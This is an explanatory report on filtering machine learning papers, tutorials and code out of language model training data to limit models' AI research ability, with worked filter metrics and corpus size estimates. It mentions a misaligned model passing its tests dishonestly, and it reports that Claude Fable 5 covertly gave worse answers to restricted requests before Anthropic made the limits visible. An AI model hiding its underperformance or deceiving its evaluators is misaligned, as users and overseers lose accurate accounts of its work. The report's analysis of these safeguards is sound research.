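# Filtering machine learning papers and code out of language model training data

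## What the proposal is and why anyone makes it

Before training a language model, developers filter the training data to remove material they do not want the model to learn from, such as duplicates, pornography and some copyrighted text. Some people propose that they also remove machine learning papers, tutorials and code, which explain how to build and study systems like the model itself. A model trained without this material would presumably be worse at AI research, and so less able to speed up the development of AI.

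### How a model learns, and where a filter comes in

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a program shows the model some text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. The program repeats this across the pretraining corpus, which is trillions of words of web pages, papers, books and code. The model picks up knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, it has to learn some chemistry to get good at predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook, and training on a corpus without chemistry would not adjust the weights in that direction.

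Developers usually follow this with midtraining, a shorter late stage on higher-quality or specialised text, and then with post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small research models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of data-centre chip.

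Developers filter a corpus before training a model on it. The crudest filter is a blocklist, which flags any document containing certain words or phrases. A classifier is more flexible. It scores each document for how likely it is to belong to the unwanted category, and the developer removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. The proposal applies these familiar methods to a new target, machine learning papers and code. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists deduplication and classification among the ways it cleaned the training data for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

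Developers more commonly restrict a model after it has learned the material. Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A cleverly worded prompt may still reach it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. Unlearning tries to damage the knowledge itself, but researchers at Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post on filtering that it can be hard to fully remove harmful content with existing methods without hurting other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that adversaries easily bypass methods applied after pretraining, and that pretraining is the natural place to intervene. Filtering has had some success in other subjects, most notably in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, where it brought scores on a test of hazardous biology close to chance.

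Filtering is less flexible than refusal. The developer must decide what to remove before an expensive training run begins, and can correct a mistake only with more training. A company can turn off refusals for a customer it trusts, but a model that never learned something lacks that knowledge no matter who uses it, including the company's own staff.

### How to score a filter

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, and 50 of them are about machine learning. The prevalence of machine learning, meaning its true share of the corpus, is 5%. A classifier with a fairly low threshold removes 60 documents, of which 45 are about machine learning and 15 are harmless, such as articles on ordinary statistics.

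Precision is the share of removed material that belonged to the target category, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of all target material that the filter removed: 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless material that the filter wrongly removed, which is 15 out of 950, or about 1.6%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the worse of the two:

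F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the developer raises the threshold, so that the classifier removes only the documents it scores highest.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 60 | 32 |
| Of these, about machine learning | 45 | 30 |
| Precision | 75% | 94% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1.6% | 0.2% |
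| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The filter now removes fewer harmless documents, but it leaves 20 machine learning documents in the corpus instead of 5. This trade-off is usual, and Google explains in its introductory machine learning course that the right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A developer who worries about machine learning documents getting through will want high recall, while one who worries about making the model less capable will want high precision. F1 weighs the two equally, so it can mislead a developer who cares more about one of them. Accuracy is even more misleading when the category is rare, because a filter that removed nothing would classify 950 of these 1,000 documents correctly.

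The false-positive rate also makes the filter look more precise than it is. At the lower threshold the rate is only 1.6%, but a quarter of what the filter removed was harmless, because harmless documents outnumber the others nineteen to one.

### Millidge's proposal

An early statement of the idea is *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, a blog post of 28 May 2023 by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He wanted to keep a model from learning how it works and how people test it, since a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its makers') would need that knowledge to pass the tests dishonestly. He thought developers could make models a good deal safer this way with almost no loss of general ability.

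In the simplest version of the plan, developers would stop training on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the other main sites that discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They would also stop training on the machine learning sections of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. Millidge calls this "the sledgehammer approach". He says finer distinctions are possible but would err on the side of removing too much, because some documents will slip through anyway. Developers could enforce the rule through a joint agreement, or a single laboratory could adopt it alone. Under the existing voluntary scheme, authors add a unique marker called a "canary string" to posts they want developers to leave out. Millidge thought this too weak because it depends on each author knowing about the marker and caring enough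 to add it.

Millidge guesses that removing the two forums and the machine learning sections of arXiv would take out about 80% of the material he was concerned about, but he gives no count to support the figure. That material is concentrated in a few places. Practical knowledge of how to train a model is far more scattered, across code repositories, software documentation, course notes and question-and-answer sites, so the 80% figure does not apply to it.

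He takes up four objections, and his replies hold up unevenly once the aim shifts from hiding tests to limiting research.

Some plans for AI safety rely on AI systems to do alignment research, and a model trained on nothing about the field would be a poor assistant. Millidge answers that developers could filter first, check that the resulting model is safe, and only then fine-tune it (train it further, on a narrower set of text) on alignment research while monitoring it closely. He adds that some specialised training like this would probably be necessary anyway, and that the most sensitive details, such as exact test protocols, could still be left out. This is a reasonable answer for his purpose, which is to keep information from the model, because the developer decides what the model is trained on next. It is a much weaker defence of a cap on AI research. If a modest amount of fine-tuning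 can turn a filtered model into a competent alignment researcher, a similar amount might turn it into a competent researcher on AI in general, and the people who hold the weights may want that result.

The removal might also make the model less capable in general. Millidge notes some evidence that training on code improves general reasoning, and machine learning papers, as high-quality text, might have a similar effect. He would be surprised if removing the alignment forums, which are small, made the model worse, but he does not say the same of the papers. He would accept some loss of capability. If the loss were too great, he suggests that developers might train on plausible but subtly wrong alignment texts written by language models, which would also mislead a model that meant to cheat.

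Millidge is most dismissive of the objection that good training text is running out and none should be wasted. He replies that alignment material is a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and that developers already discard good text for legal reasons that have little to do with safety. This is hard to dispute if only two forums are filtered out. Whether it holds for all machine learning papers and code depends on how much of that material there is, which Millidge does not estimate.

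Finally, Millidge concedes that filters may miss some material and that a superintelligent system might work out for itself what they remove. He still thinks filtering would very likely have some effect. He considers a partial effect enough because he believes the cost is low, and the whole case depends on that assumption.

One reader of the forum version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, thought that cutting whole sites was too crude to do much good. The reader proposed using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to search the data for a narrow set of topics, such as how people will test AIs for deception. Millidge replied that his version was the "broadest and crudest thing that will work" and that using language models to rank documents was an interesting idea. The reader's approach makes sense for hiding tests, since the list of truly sensitive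 documents may be short. Limiting research ability calls for removing more, because no short list of documents contains the skill of training a neural network.

### Capping AI research ability

The proposal examined here aims to limit AI research ability, meaning how well a model can design, run and interpret machine learning experiments, as distinct from reciting facts about the field. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the worry behind the proposal at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and leave human intelligence far behind. The idea stayed abstract for half a century. According to Conitzer, it has become an active project at AI companies within a few years, and it alarms many of the people involved.

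Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* uses the usual definition of recursive self-improvement, which is the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of newly merged code at Anthropic. The company does not think recursive self-improvement is inevitable, but warns that it might raise the risk of humans losing control, because any weakness in how people secure, monitor and shape such systems would matter much more.

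The speed-up can be worrying even if AI does not do all of the work. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that soon found it needed a clearer definition, because it was unsure whether to count cases where humans still do some of the steps but AI makes the whole process much faster. He remarks that this already seems to be happening. A cap on a model's ability to do AI research could therefore be useful even if it only made the model slower or more dependent on people who know the field.

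Anthropic argues in the same essay that AI advances mostly when researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and only rarely through flashes of insight. If that is right, a filter that removed every research paper but left the training code and troubleshooting threads would miss much of the knowledge it needs to remove.

The clearest attempt so far to act on this motive blocks requests instead of filtering machine learning out of the training data, so the knowledge remains in the model's weights. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes classifiers that monitor users' requests and step in when someone seeks help building frontier language models, for instance with pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. Anthropic says it is concerned that the model could speed up other developers who lack matching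 safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

The reaction to Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 suggests some of the objections a filter would meet. At first, Fable gave deliberately worse answers to restricted requests without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported an outcry within hours, although Anthropic expected the measure to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised and made the limits visible. The main complaint was about secrecy, but there were others. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic says its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. A developer could less easily promise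 this of a training-data filter, which is applied long before anyone knows who will use the model or what they will ask.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Filtering looks better on this point in principle, because a company that filtered its only model would restrict itself too. But the company could train a second, unfiltered model for its own researchers, and it would have a strong reason to, because giving up AI research ability would mean giving up a tool its rivals keep. Conitzer reports that people at the October event compared the wider race to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead although all would be better off if none did. (Others there thought the comparison wrong.) Millidge's joint agreement therefore matters more for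 this aim than it did for his own.

The case for filtering depends on the filter working. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have removed machine learning content from a corpus, trained a model on the remainder, and measured how well that model does AI research.

The closest existing experiment is by Tice and colleagues, who tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Their blocklist targeted general discussion of AI and sinister non-human intelligences, such as HAL 9000, and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. On one set of test questions, the model trained without this material chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI worked better, reducing the rate to 9%. That is a reason to prefer adding text to removing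 it when the goal is good behaviour, but apart from Millidge's deliberately false documents, it is hard to see what one could add to make a model worse at training neural networks.

The experiment shows that developers can remove a large body of AI-related text and still get a working model. It provides very little evidence about research ability. Tice and colleagues meant to preserve basic knowledge of AI, and they measured behaviour and general skills. A model of 6.9 billion parameters would probably have been a poor researcher even without the filtering, so an informative test would need a considerably larger model and a larger budget.

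## Deciding what counts as machine learning content

A developer can't measure a classifier's precision or recall until someone decides which documents belong to the target category. Usually people label a sample of documents, and the developer compares the classifier's choices with theirs. If the labellers are told only to look for "machine learning", one will mark a paper that uses a neural network to count whales and another will not, so the classifier's scores will partly reflect their disagreements. With a written rule that covers such papers, the labellers can treat them consistently.

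The choice of rule can change a classifier's scores more than any improvement to the classifier would. Suppose a corpus contains 50 machine learning research papers, 100 machine learning tutorials, 200 papers from other sciences that use machine learning as a tool, and a lot of unrelated text. A classifier removes 100 documents: 40 of the research papers, 30 of the tutorials, 20 of the papers from other sciences, and 10 unrelated documents.

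| Rule for what belongs | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers only | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Research papers and tutorials | 70% | 47% | 0.56 |
| All three kinds | 90% | 26% | 0.40 |

The classifier removed the same documents each time. A developer who chose the rule for what counts as machine learning content afterwards could report either 90% precision or 80% recall, but not both.

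The rule also has to cover mixed documents. A long article on hospital management may contain one paragraph about training a model to predict readmissions. The simplest approach is to judge each document by its main subject. This keeps the article in the training data, but the paragraph about machine learning stays in too.

### Six possible targets

A developer could draw the boundary in at least six places, each taking in everything inside the one before.

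The narrowest target is frontier methods, meaning text and code about how to build, train and run large language models at the scale of the leading companies. This includes pretraining pipelines, ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips, and the design of the chips themselves. Removing this material directly addresses the worry that AI will speed up frontier development, and it would remove fairly little unrelated material, mostly work on supercomputers and networks. Some safety research would also be lost. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about Anthropic's attempt to draw a similar line, points out that much technical safety work is close to frontier development, including research on training models to be safe and on how they work internally.

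This target is difficult to define because what counts as frontier research changes over time. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) gives the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Models like it were frontier research projects five years earlier, and Ready now fine-tunes them for his small travel company. A filter would define the frontier as of the date of the training run and leave in the older methods that newer ones build on.

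A wider target is machine learning research, which adds papers whose main contribution is a method, theory or finding about any kind of learning system. The reason to include them is that ideas from one field are used in others. Residual connections, which let each layer of a network add to its input instead of replacing it, became widely known through a 2015 paper on image recognition, and large language models now rely on them. The wider target would also remove research on robustness, fairness and explaining a model's decisions, which people use to find faults in AI systems.

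The next category is teaching material: tutorials, library manuals, course notes, forum answers and example code. A model that had never seen a research paper could still learn from these how to prepare data, start a training run and work out why it failed. If Anthropic is right that AI advances mostly by trying things and fixing what fails, this may well be the most important material to remove. But economists, biologists and marketing departments use the same material, so without it the model would lose a lot of its ability to do ordinary data analysis.

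Applied papers come from other sciences and use machine learning as a tool. Their methods sections often describe a complete experiment, including the network, the data, the settings and the checks on the result. Keeping these papers gives the model many worked examples, but removing them also removes scientific results on subjects such as weather forecasting, medical scans and particle collisions. Neyshabur complained that Anthropic's limits would deny cancer researchers help with the AI part of their work, and filtering out applied papers would also leave the model with less information about cancer itself.

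A developer might go further and remove the foundations of machine learning: statistics, optimisation, linear algebra and the programming of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. This would be meant to stop a capable model from working out machine learning from those foundations. It would also remove much of what a mathematics degree covers, along with large parts of physics, engineering, economics and computer graphics. The resulting model would probably not be worth selling, even before counting the damage that narrower filters might do to neighbouring skills.

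The broadest target adds general talk about AI, such as news, opinion, policy documents and science fiction. The reasons to remove this material concern the model's behaviour, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Removing it does almost nothing to limit research ability, because articles about chatbots don't teach how to train one. It comes last here because a rule that covers everything about AI would include it, but a developer could also remove it alone.

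If the purpose is to limit AI research, it seems most sensible to define machine learning content as material that teaches the field, meaning text or code whose main subject is building, training or studying machine learning systems. This definition leaves out papers that apply machine learning, foundational subjects and general discussion. It is a judgement about benefits and drawbacks that nobody has measured, and evidence that models learn a great deal about machine learning from applied papers would be a reason to widen it.

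### Five hard documents

Short definitions tend to look clear until someone has to apply them. Here is how the rule handles five awkward cases.

| Document | Narrowest target that includes it | Does the main-subject rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on predicting protein structure | Applied papers, or machine learning research if the main contribution is a new network | Depends on the paper |
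| Forum answer about scikit-learn | Teaching material | Yes |
| Textbook on convex optimisation | Foundations | No |
| GPU code for multiplying matrices | Foundations, or frontier methods if someone wrote it to train language models | Depends on its purpose |
| News story about a chatbot | General talk about AI | No |

A protein-structure paper may or may not count as machine learning content, because the term covers two very different kinds of document. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, describes a new network design in detail as well as its results in biology. A later paper might use AlphaFold to study a single enzyme and contain nothing about training a network. The two share so much vocabulary that a blocklist would probably treat them alike. A labeller who asks about the main contribution can separate them,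 but the AlphaFold paper remains a close call because it would teach a model something useful about designing networks and its subject also matters to medicine. The rule should state which consideration takes priority. If the aim is to limit research ability, the paper should probably be removed.

Suppose someone on a forum asks why a model built with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for older and simpler machine learning methods, scores 99% in testing but fails in use. Another user explains that information from the test data leaked into the training data. The answer is short and has nothing to do with language models. But spotting this mistake is a large part of running a trustworthy experiment, so the answer bears more directly on AI research ability than many papers do. It would also help a hospital statistician, so losing it is a real drawback of a rule that draws the boundary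 around teaching material.

Convex optimisation is the mathematics of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and engineers use it to run power grids and plan flight paths. A textbook on it will probably explain gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping downhill, which is also the basis of how neural networks learn. A filter that judges documents by their main subject would keep the book. A stricter filter, such as one that removes any document that would make its reader better at machine learning, would remove both this book and calculus textbooks.

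The matrix code is the hardest of the five to label. It is a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. Multiplying matrices takes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, but physicists also do it in simulations, and the file may not mention either use. A labeller would have to look at the rest of the repository to learn what the code was for. Even then, a kernel written for fluid dynamics might work well in a training run.

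A person can easily see that the news story contains no technique. It is difficult only for a crude filter, which might flag it for the phrase "large language model" but let the matrix code through.

### Why arXiv's own labels mislead

Authors who post a paper on arXiv choose a category for it and can add others. These labels are free and cover a huge number of papers, which makes them a convenient rule for deciding what counts as machine learning. A classifier trained on them learns the same rule, even if nobody intended it to.

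In its *Category Taxonomy*, arXiv describes cs.LG, the main machine learning category, as covering all aspects of machine learning research, but also as "an appropriate primary category for applications of machine learning methods". The whale paper could therefore appear there alongside papers on new ways to train networks. The category stat.ML is for machine learning papers with a statistical or theoretical grounding, so it contains less work from other fields but leaves out much practical machine learning work.

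Many of the most important papers on language models are in other categories. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, has cs.CL as its primary category. cs.CL covers natural language processing, in which *Category Taxonomy* includes computational linguistics, speech and text retrieval, so it also contains studies of grammar that have nothing to do with training models. The paper on residual connections is in cs.CV, which covers computer vision, image processing and pattern recognition. A developer who kept all cs.CV papers because they are about images would leave in the paper on residual connections, which are a standard part of language models.

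The arXiv category cs.AI officially covers all areas of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language, which have their own categories. It includes expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation and planning. In practice, many language model papers also list cs.AI as a secondary category, so neither its name nor its official description is a reliable guide to what it contains.

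Machine learning also appears outside these five. According to *Category Taxonomy*, cs.NE covers neural networks along with genetic algorithms and artificial life. The audio category covers machine learning and lists deep learning among its topics, and the signal processing category includes "signal processing for machine learning". Systems and control lists reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, among its application areas.

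arXiv's subject labels are least reliable for the narrowest filtering target. A paper on splitting a training run across thousands of chips could reasonably go in cs.DC, for distributed and parallel computing, and a paper on designing those chips could go in cs.AR, for hardware architecture. Neither category's description mentions machine learning. Removing cs.LG and stat.ML would therefore remove papers that apply machine learning to whales, but might leave in papers on how to build a training cluster. Also removing cs.DC and cs.AR would catch those papers, along with a great deal of computer science unrelated to AI.

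Millidge's plan to drop "the machine learning sections" of arXiv requires deciding which categories count. He would accept removing too much, so he could drop every category likely to contain machine learning papers. Web pages and code, which make up most of a corpus, have no arXiv labels, so the developer has to write a rule for them anyway.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

Anthropic had to draw a similar line for its safeguard on Claude Fable 5. The safeguard screened requests rather than training data, so it provides no evidence about what a model would lose by never reading the material. It does provide a written boundary that many people immediately tried to interpret.

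The original system card, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes, gave the safeguards' scope as "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model), which is very close to the frontier methods target. Anthropic expected the affected requests, about 0.03% of traffic, to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The 0.03% figure is the share of traffic that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect, whether correctly or by mistake, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also does not indicate how much of a training corpus concerns frontier development, because the mix of requests people make to Claude differs from the mix of writing on the web.

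Anthropic also had a much broader rule in its consumer terms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the terms forbid customers to build competing products, which they say includes using Claude to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this would cover the person with the scikit-learn question. A vague contract can work because the company chooses when to enforce it, but a classifier has to decide on every request.

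Many of the objections were about where the line was drawn. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* doubts that frontier development can be clearly separated from the rest of AI research, and expects the classifier to catch more than Anthropic intended, as Anthropic's earlier classifiers did. Ready made a similar complaint on behalf of ordinary software companies, which now train and fine-tune their own models.

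The initial secrecy made this worse. Critics feared that it would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had reached its limit or Anthropic had held it back. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct, because users had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise by complaining about false positives, which they cannot do when the mistakes are hidden from them.

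Anthropic defended its use of an invisible safeguard even as it reversed the decision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement from the company's account for developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand people probing for its limits, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. The company now called this "the wrong tradeoff". The reasoning is plausible, since a notice lets an attacker see whether each attempt has worked. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises a good question: if secrecy is so effective, why did Anthropic not use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous?

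From that week, flagged requests went visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who connect to Claude through their own software instead got a refusal with a stated reason. Goldman reported an Anthropic spokesperson's warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that the company had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The revised description no longer includes the 0.03% estimate.

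One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already seen the new notice. They had asked Fable to check and try to fix some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and the request went to Opus 4.8. This is a single anecdote, but it is the sort of error one would expect. The request was about machine learning research and apparently not about building a frontier model.

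*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately has its cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A corpus filter set to catch nearly all frontier methods would likewise remove some related but ordinary machine learning content.

The stated scope has shifted since June. Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic had clarified to *The Register* that it covers data pipelines for frontier-scale language models and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1, mentions distributed training infrastructure, chip design and the same kernels. Anthropic has therefore faced the matrix code problem too, and its answer depends partly on which chip the code is for.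 That is a neat solution for requests, and it might work for some files in a corpus, since code often specifies its hardware. It would miss a kernel for a common GPU, however useful for training.

According to the same help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A document can therefore trigger the safeguard even if the user's question is harmless, which is the closest this system comes to filtering documents.

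It is hard to know how accurate the classifier has become. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. The company still charges customers for these refusals, citing the low volume of false positives it had measured in this category as of September 2026. But a classifier can produce few false positives and still have poor precision. If it flagged 0.03% of requests and were wrong half the time, it would wrongly stop only three requests in every 20,000. Most users would never notice, but half of the refusals received by people who work on training infrastructure would be mistakes.

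Two features of Anthropic's approach would be hard to apply to a training corpus. First, the guide defines the category by whether a request could help someone develop competing AI models. A conversation often reveals what the user is trying to build, but the text of a manual on distributed training is the same whether a rival laboratory or a climate modeller uses it, so a rule for documents has to rest on their content. Second, Anthropic can adjust the line for each model. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a similar classifier applies to the newer Claude Opus 5.5 but not to Opus 5, and the company matches its safeguards to what each model can do. A developer can't adjust a pretraining filter this way, because it has to set the boundary before training, when it can only predict the model's abilities.

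## How much of arXiv and the web is about machine learning

### Counting papers on arXiv

arXiv is the easiest place to start, because authors put every paper in at least one category and arXiv publishes the totals. In 2025 it received 136,823 new computer science papers, according to its *Article statistics for 2025*. Authors cross-listed another 15,395 in computer science that they had posted mainly under another field, such as physics. The monthly number of new papers rose from 8,432 in January to a peak of 13,732 in October.

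arXiv's running total for all subjects stood at 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026, according to its page *Monthly Submissions* (2026). The archive passed two million in January 2022, so it has grown by an average of roughly 234,000 papers a year since then, and faster recently. The total for 2025 was probably between 250,000 and 300,000, which would make computer science about half of arXiv.

Machine learning is harder to count. Websites that tally arXiv papers list about 45,000 for 2025 in cs.LG, the main machine learning category, and a similar number in cs.AI. arXiv's own listings look consistent with this. *Authors and titles for 2026* had 19,667 papers under cs.AI by about 10 May, and *Authors and titles for July 2026* has 4,580. At that pace cs.AI would end the year with about 55,000.

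It is tempting to add the two categories together and conclude that arXiv received 90,000 machine learning papers in 2025, but many papers are in both. One example in *Authors and titles for October 2025* is a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as it grows. Its authors put it in cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CL, so anyone who added up those three categories would count it three times. The number of papers in at least one of two categories is

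papers in the first + papers in the second − papers in both

Together, cs.AI and cs.LG contain between 45,000 different papers (if every cs.AI paper is also in cs.LG) and 90,000 (if none is). arXiv makes each paper's categories public, so a short program could find the exact number by counting the papers in at least one of the two.

Many important papers on language models are in other categories, such as cs.CL and cs.CV. The computer science total, which counts each paper once however many computer science categories it has, is 152,218 including cross-lists. The number of machine learning papers can't be much higher, because the total leaves out only those that appear solely in stat.ML or another category outside computer science. A good part of the total is about cryptography, networks, databases, software engineering and other subjects with their own categories. A reasonable guess is that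 80,000 to 110,000 papers from 2025, or roughly a third of arXiv, are in at least one of cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CV, cs.NE and stat.ML.

These categories include applied papers that the main-subject rule would keep in the training data, and they leave out some papers on training clusters that it would remove. Between 50,000 and 100,000 papers from 2025 probably count as machine learning content under the rule. That range is wide, but the difference matters little once papers are converted into tokens.

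### From papers to tokens

RedPajama, an open corpus for training language models, contains about 28 billion tokens from about 1.56 million arXiv papers, or about 18,000 tokens per paper. At that length, the machine learning papers from 2025 would total 0.9 to 1.8 billion tokens.

A developer would also want to remove papers from earlier years. If the number of machine learning papers has grown by about 25% a year, which is a plausible assumption, the total through the end of 2025 is about five times the number from 2025 alone. Together, these papers would contain 4.5 to 9 billion tokens.

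| Material | Tokens | Share of a 5-trillion-token corpus | Share of a 24-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers on arXiv, 2025 only | 0.9–1.8 billion | 0.02–0.04% | 0.004–0.008% |
| Machine learning papers on arXiv, all years to 2025 | 4.5–9 billion | 0.09–0.18% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Every paper on arXiv | 54 billion | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The last row is the most reliable because it doesn't require guessing which papers are about machine learning. Removing all of arXiv would shrink a 5-trillion-token corpus by only about 1%. Millidge answers the worry about wasting good text by saying that the material is a tiny fraction of the whole, and this seems to hold for research papers as well as for the alignment forums.

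A small share of the tokens can still have a large influence on the model. Developers often repeat high-quality sources several times during pretraining and concentrate them in midtraining. If a developer put every machine learning paper on arXiv into a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, the size that Tice and colleagues used, the papers would make up 9% to 18% of it. Removing arXiv would also leave copies and summaries of the same papers on conference websites, personal pages and blogs.

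### Subject codes for the web

Web pages have no categories chosen by their authors, so someone else has to assign them. The largest public attempt is Essential-Web, a collection of 23.6 billion English web documents (24 trillion tokens) that Hojel, Pust and colleagues at Essential AI describe in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025).

They began with 101 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 248.4 billion documents. They discarded about 90% of these by removing duplicates, pages in other languages and low-quality text. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairly large open model, label 104.6 million of the remaining documents. Running a model of that size on everything would have been too slow, so they used its labels to train a half-billion-parameter model that was about 50 times faster. It labelled the whole filtered collection in about a week on 512 chips.

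Each document has twelve kinds of label, including format, difficulty and subject. The subject label is a number from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a free library classification that John Mark Ockerbloom built from the 1922 edition of the Dewey Decimal system, adding newer subjects such as computer science (*About the Free Decimal Correspondence*, Everybody's Libraries). The first digit gives a broad field, and each further digit narrows it. For example, 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A document can have a second code if it fits two subjects.

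Ockerbloom's system covers every three-digit code in use but goes past the decimal point only in some places. For finer codes, Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, the dataset's documentation page, recommends a viewer on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site. LibraryThing's *MDS 006.3* lists artificial intelligence as 006.3 and, within it, machine learning as 006.31, neural networks as 006.32, natural language processing as 006.35 and machine vision as 006.37. The three-digit code 006 is too broad to use alone because it also covers computer graphics, multimedia and virtual reality.

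Hojel and colleagues report that computer science and software (codes 004 and 005) make up about 7.6% of documents, and mathematics about 0.5%. They do not report the share under 006.3, but the dataset stores each document's full code, so a simple query could count those documents.

Until someone runs that query, the books on LibraryThing offer a rough substitute. The site has 78,875 works under codes 004 and 005 and 8,821 under 006.3, a ratio of about 11%. If web pages followed the same pattern, AI would account for around 0.85% of documents. But many of the books under 006.3 are for general readers, including *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a humorous introduction to AI, and *Decoding the Universe*, which is about information theory and black holes. Counting only the four technical codes lowers the estimate to 0.2%, which is probably too low because many technical books have only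 the general code.

The web surely differs from people's bookshelves, since much of its computing content is troubleshooting threads and software downloads, which few people publish as books. In addition, 89 of the 101 snapshots date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT led people to write much more about language models. One reason to expect the opposite error is that Hojel and colleagues exempted likely mathematics and code from some of their quality filters, so technical pages are more common in Essential-Web than in the raw crawl.

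A reasonable range for machine learning content under the main-subject rule is 0.05% to 0.5% of web text. The upper end seems too high, because it would make machine learning as common as mathematics, which includes many pages of school arithmetic. In a 24-trillion-token corpus, the range corresponds to 12 to 120 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is more than all the machine learning papers on arXiv, and it doesn't include machine learning code in public repositories. A developer who removed only the relevant sections of arXiv would therefore leave most of the material in place.

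### How far to trust the labels

An actual count of 006.3 would be better than this guess, but it would have problems of its own. Hojel and colleagues compared their small model's labels with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

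On a random sample of 2,017 documents, agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for the first two and 0.63 for all three. The third digit separates 006 from ordinary programming, and the digit after the decimal point, which separates AI from computer graphics, is presumably even less reliable. The test was also lenient, because each model could give two codes and any match counted as agreement.

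The labels did much better in another test. Hojel and colleagues picked 30 websites that are almost entirely about code, such as Stack Overflow, and found that codes 004 and 005 covered about 97% of their pages. This is good evidence of high recall on obvious cases, but little evidence of recall on less obvious ones, such as a biology site with a tutorial on neural networks. The test did not measure precision.

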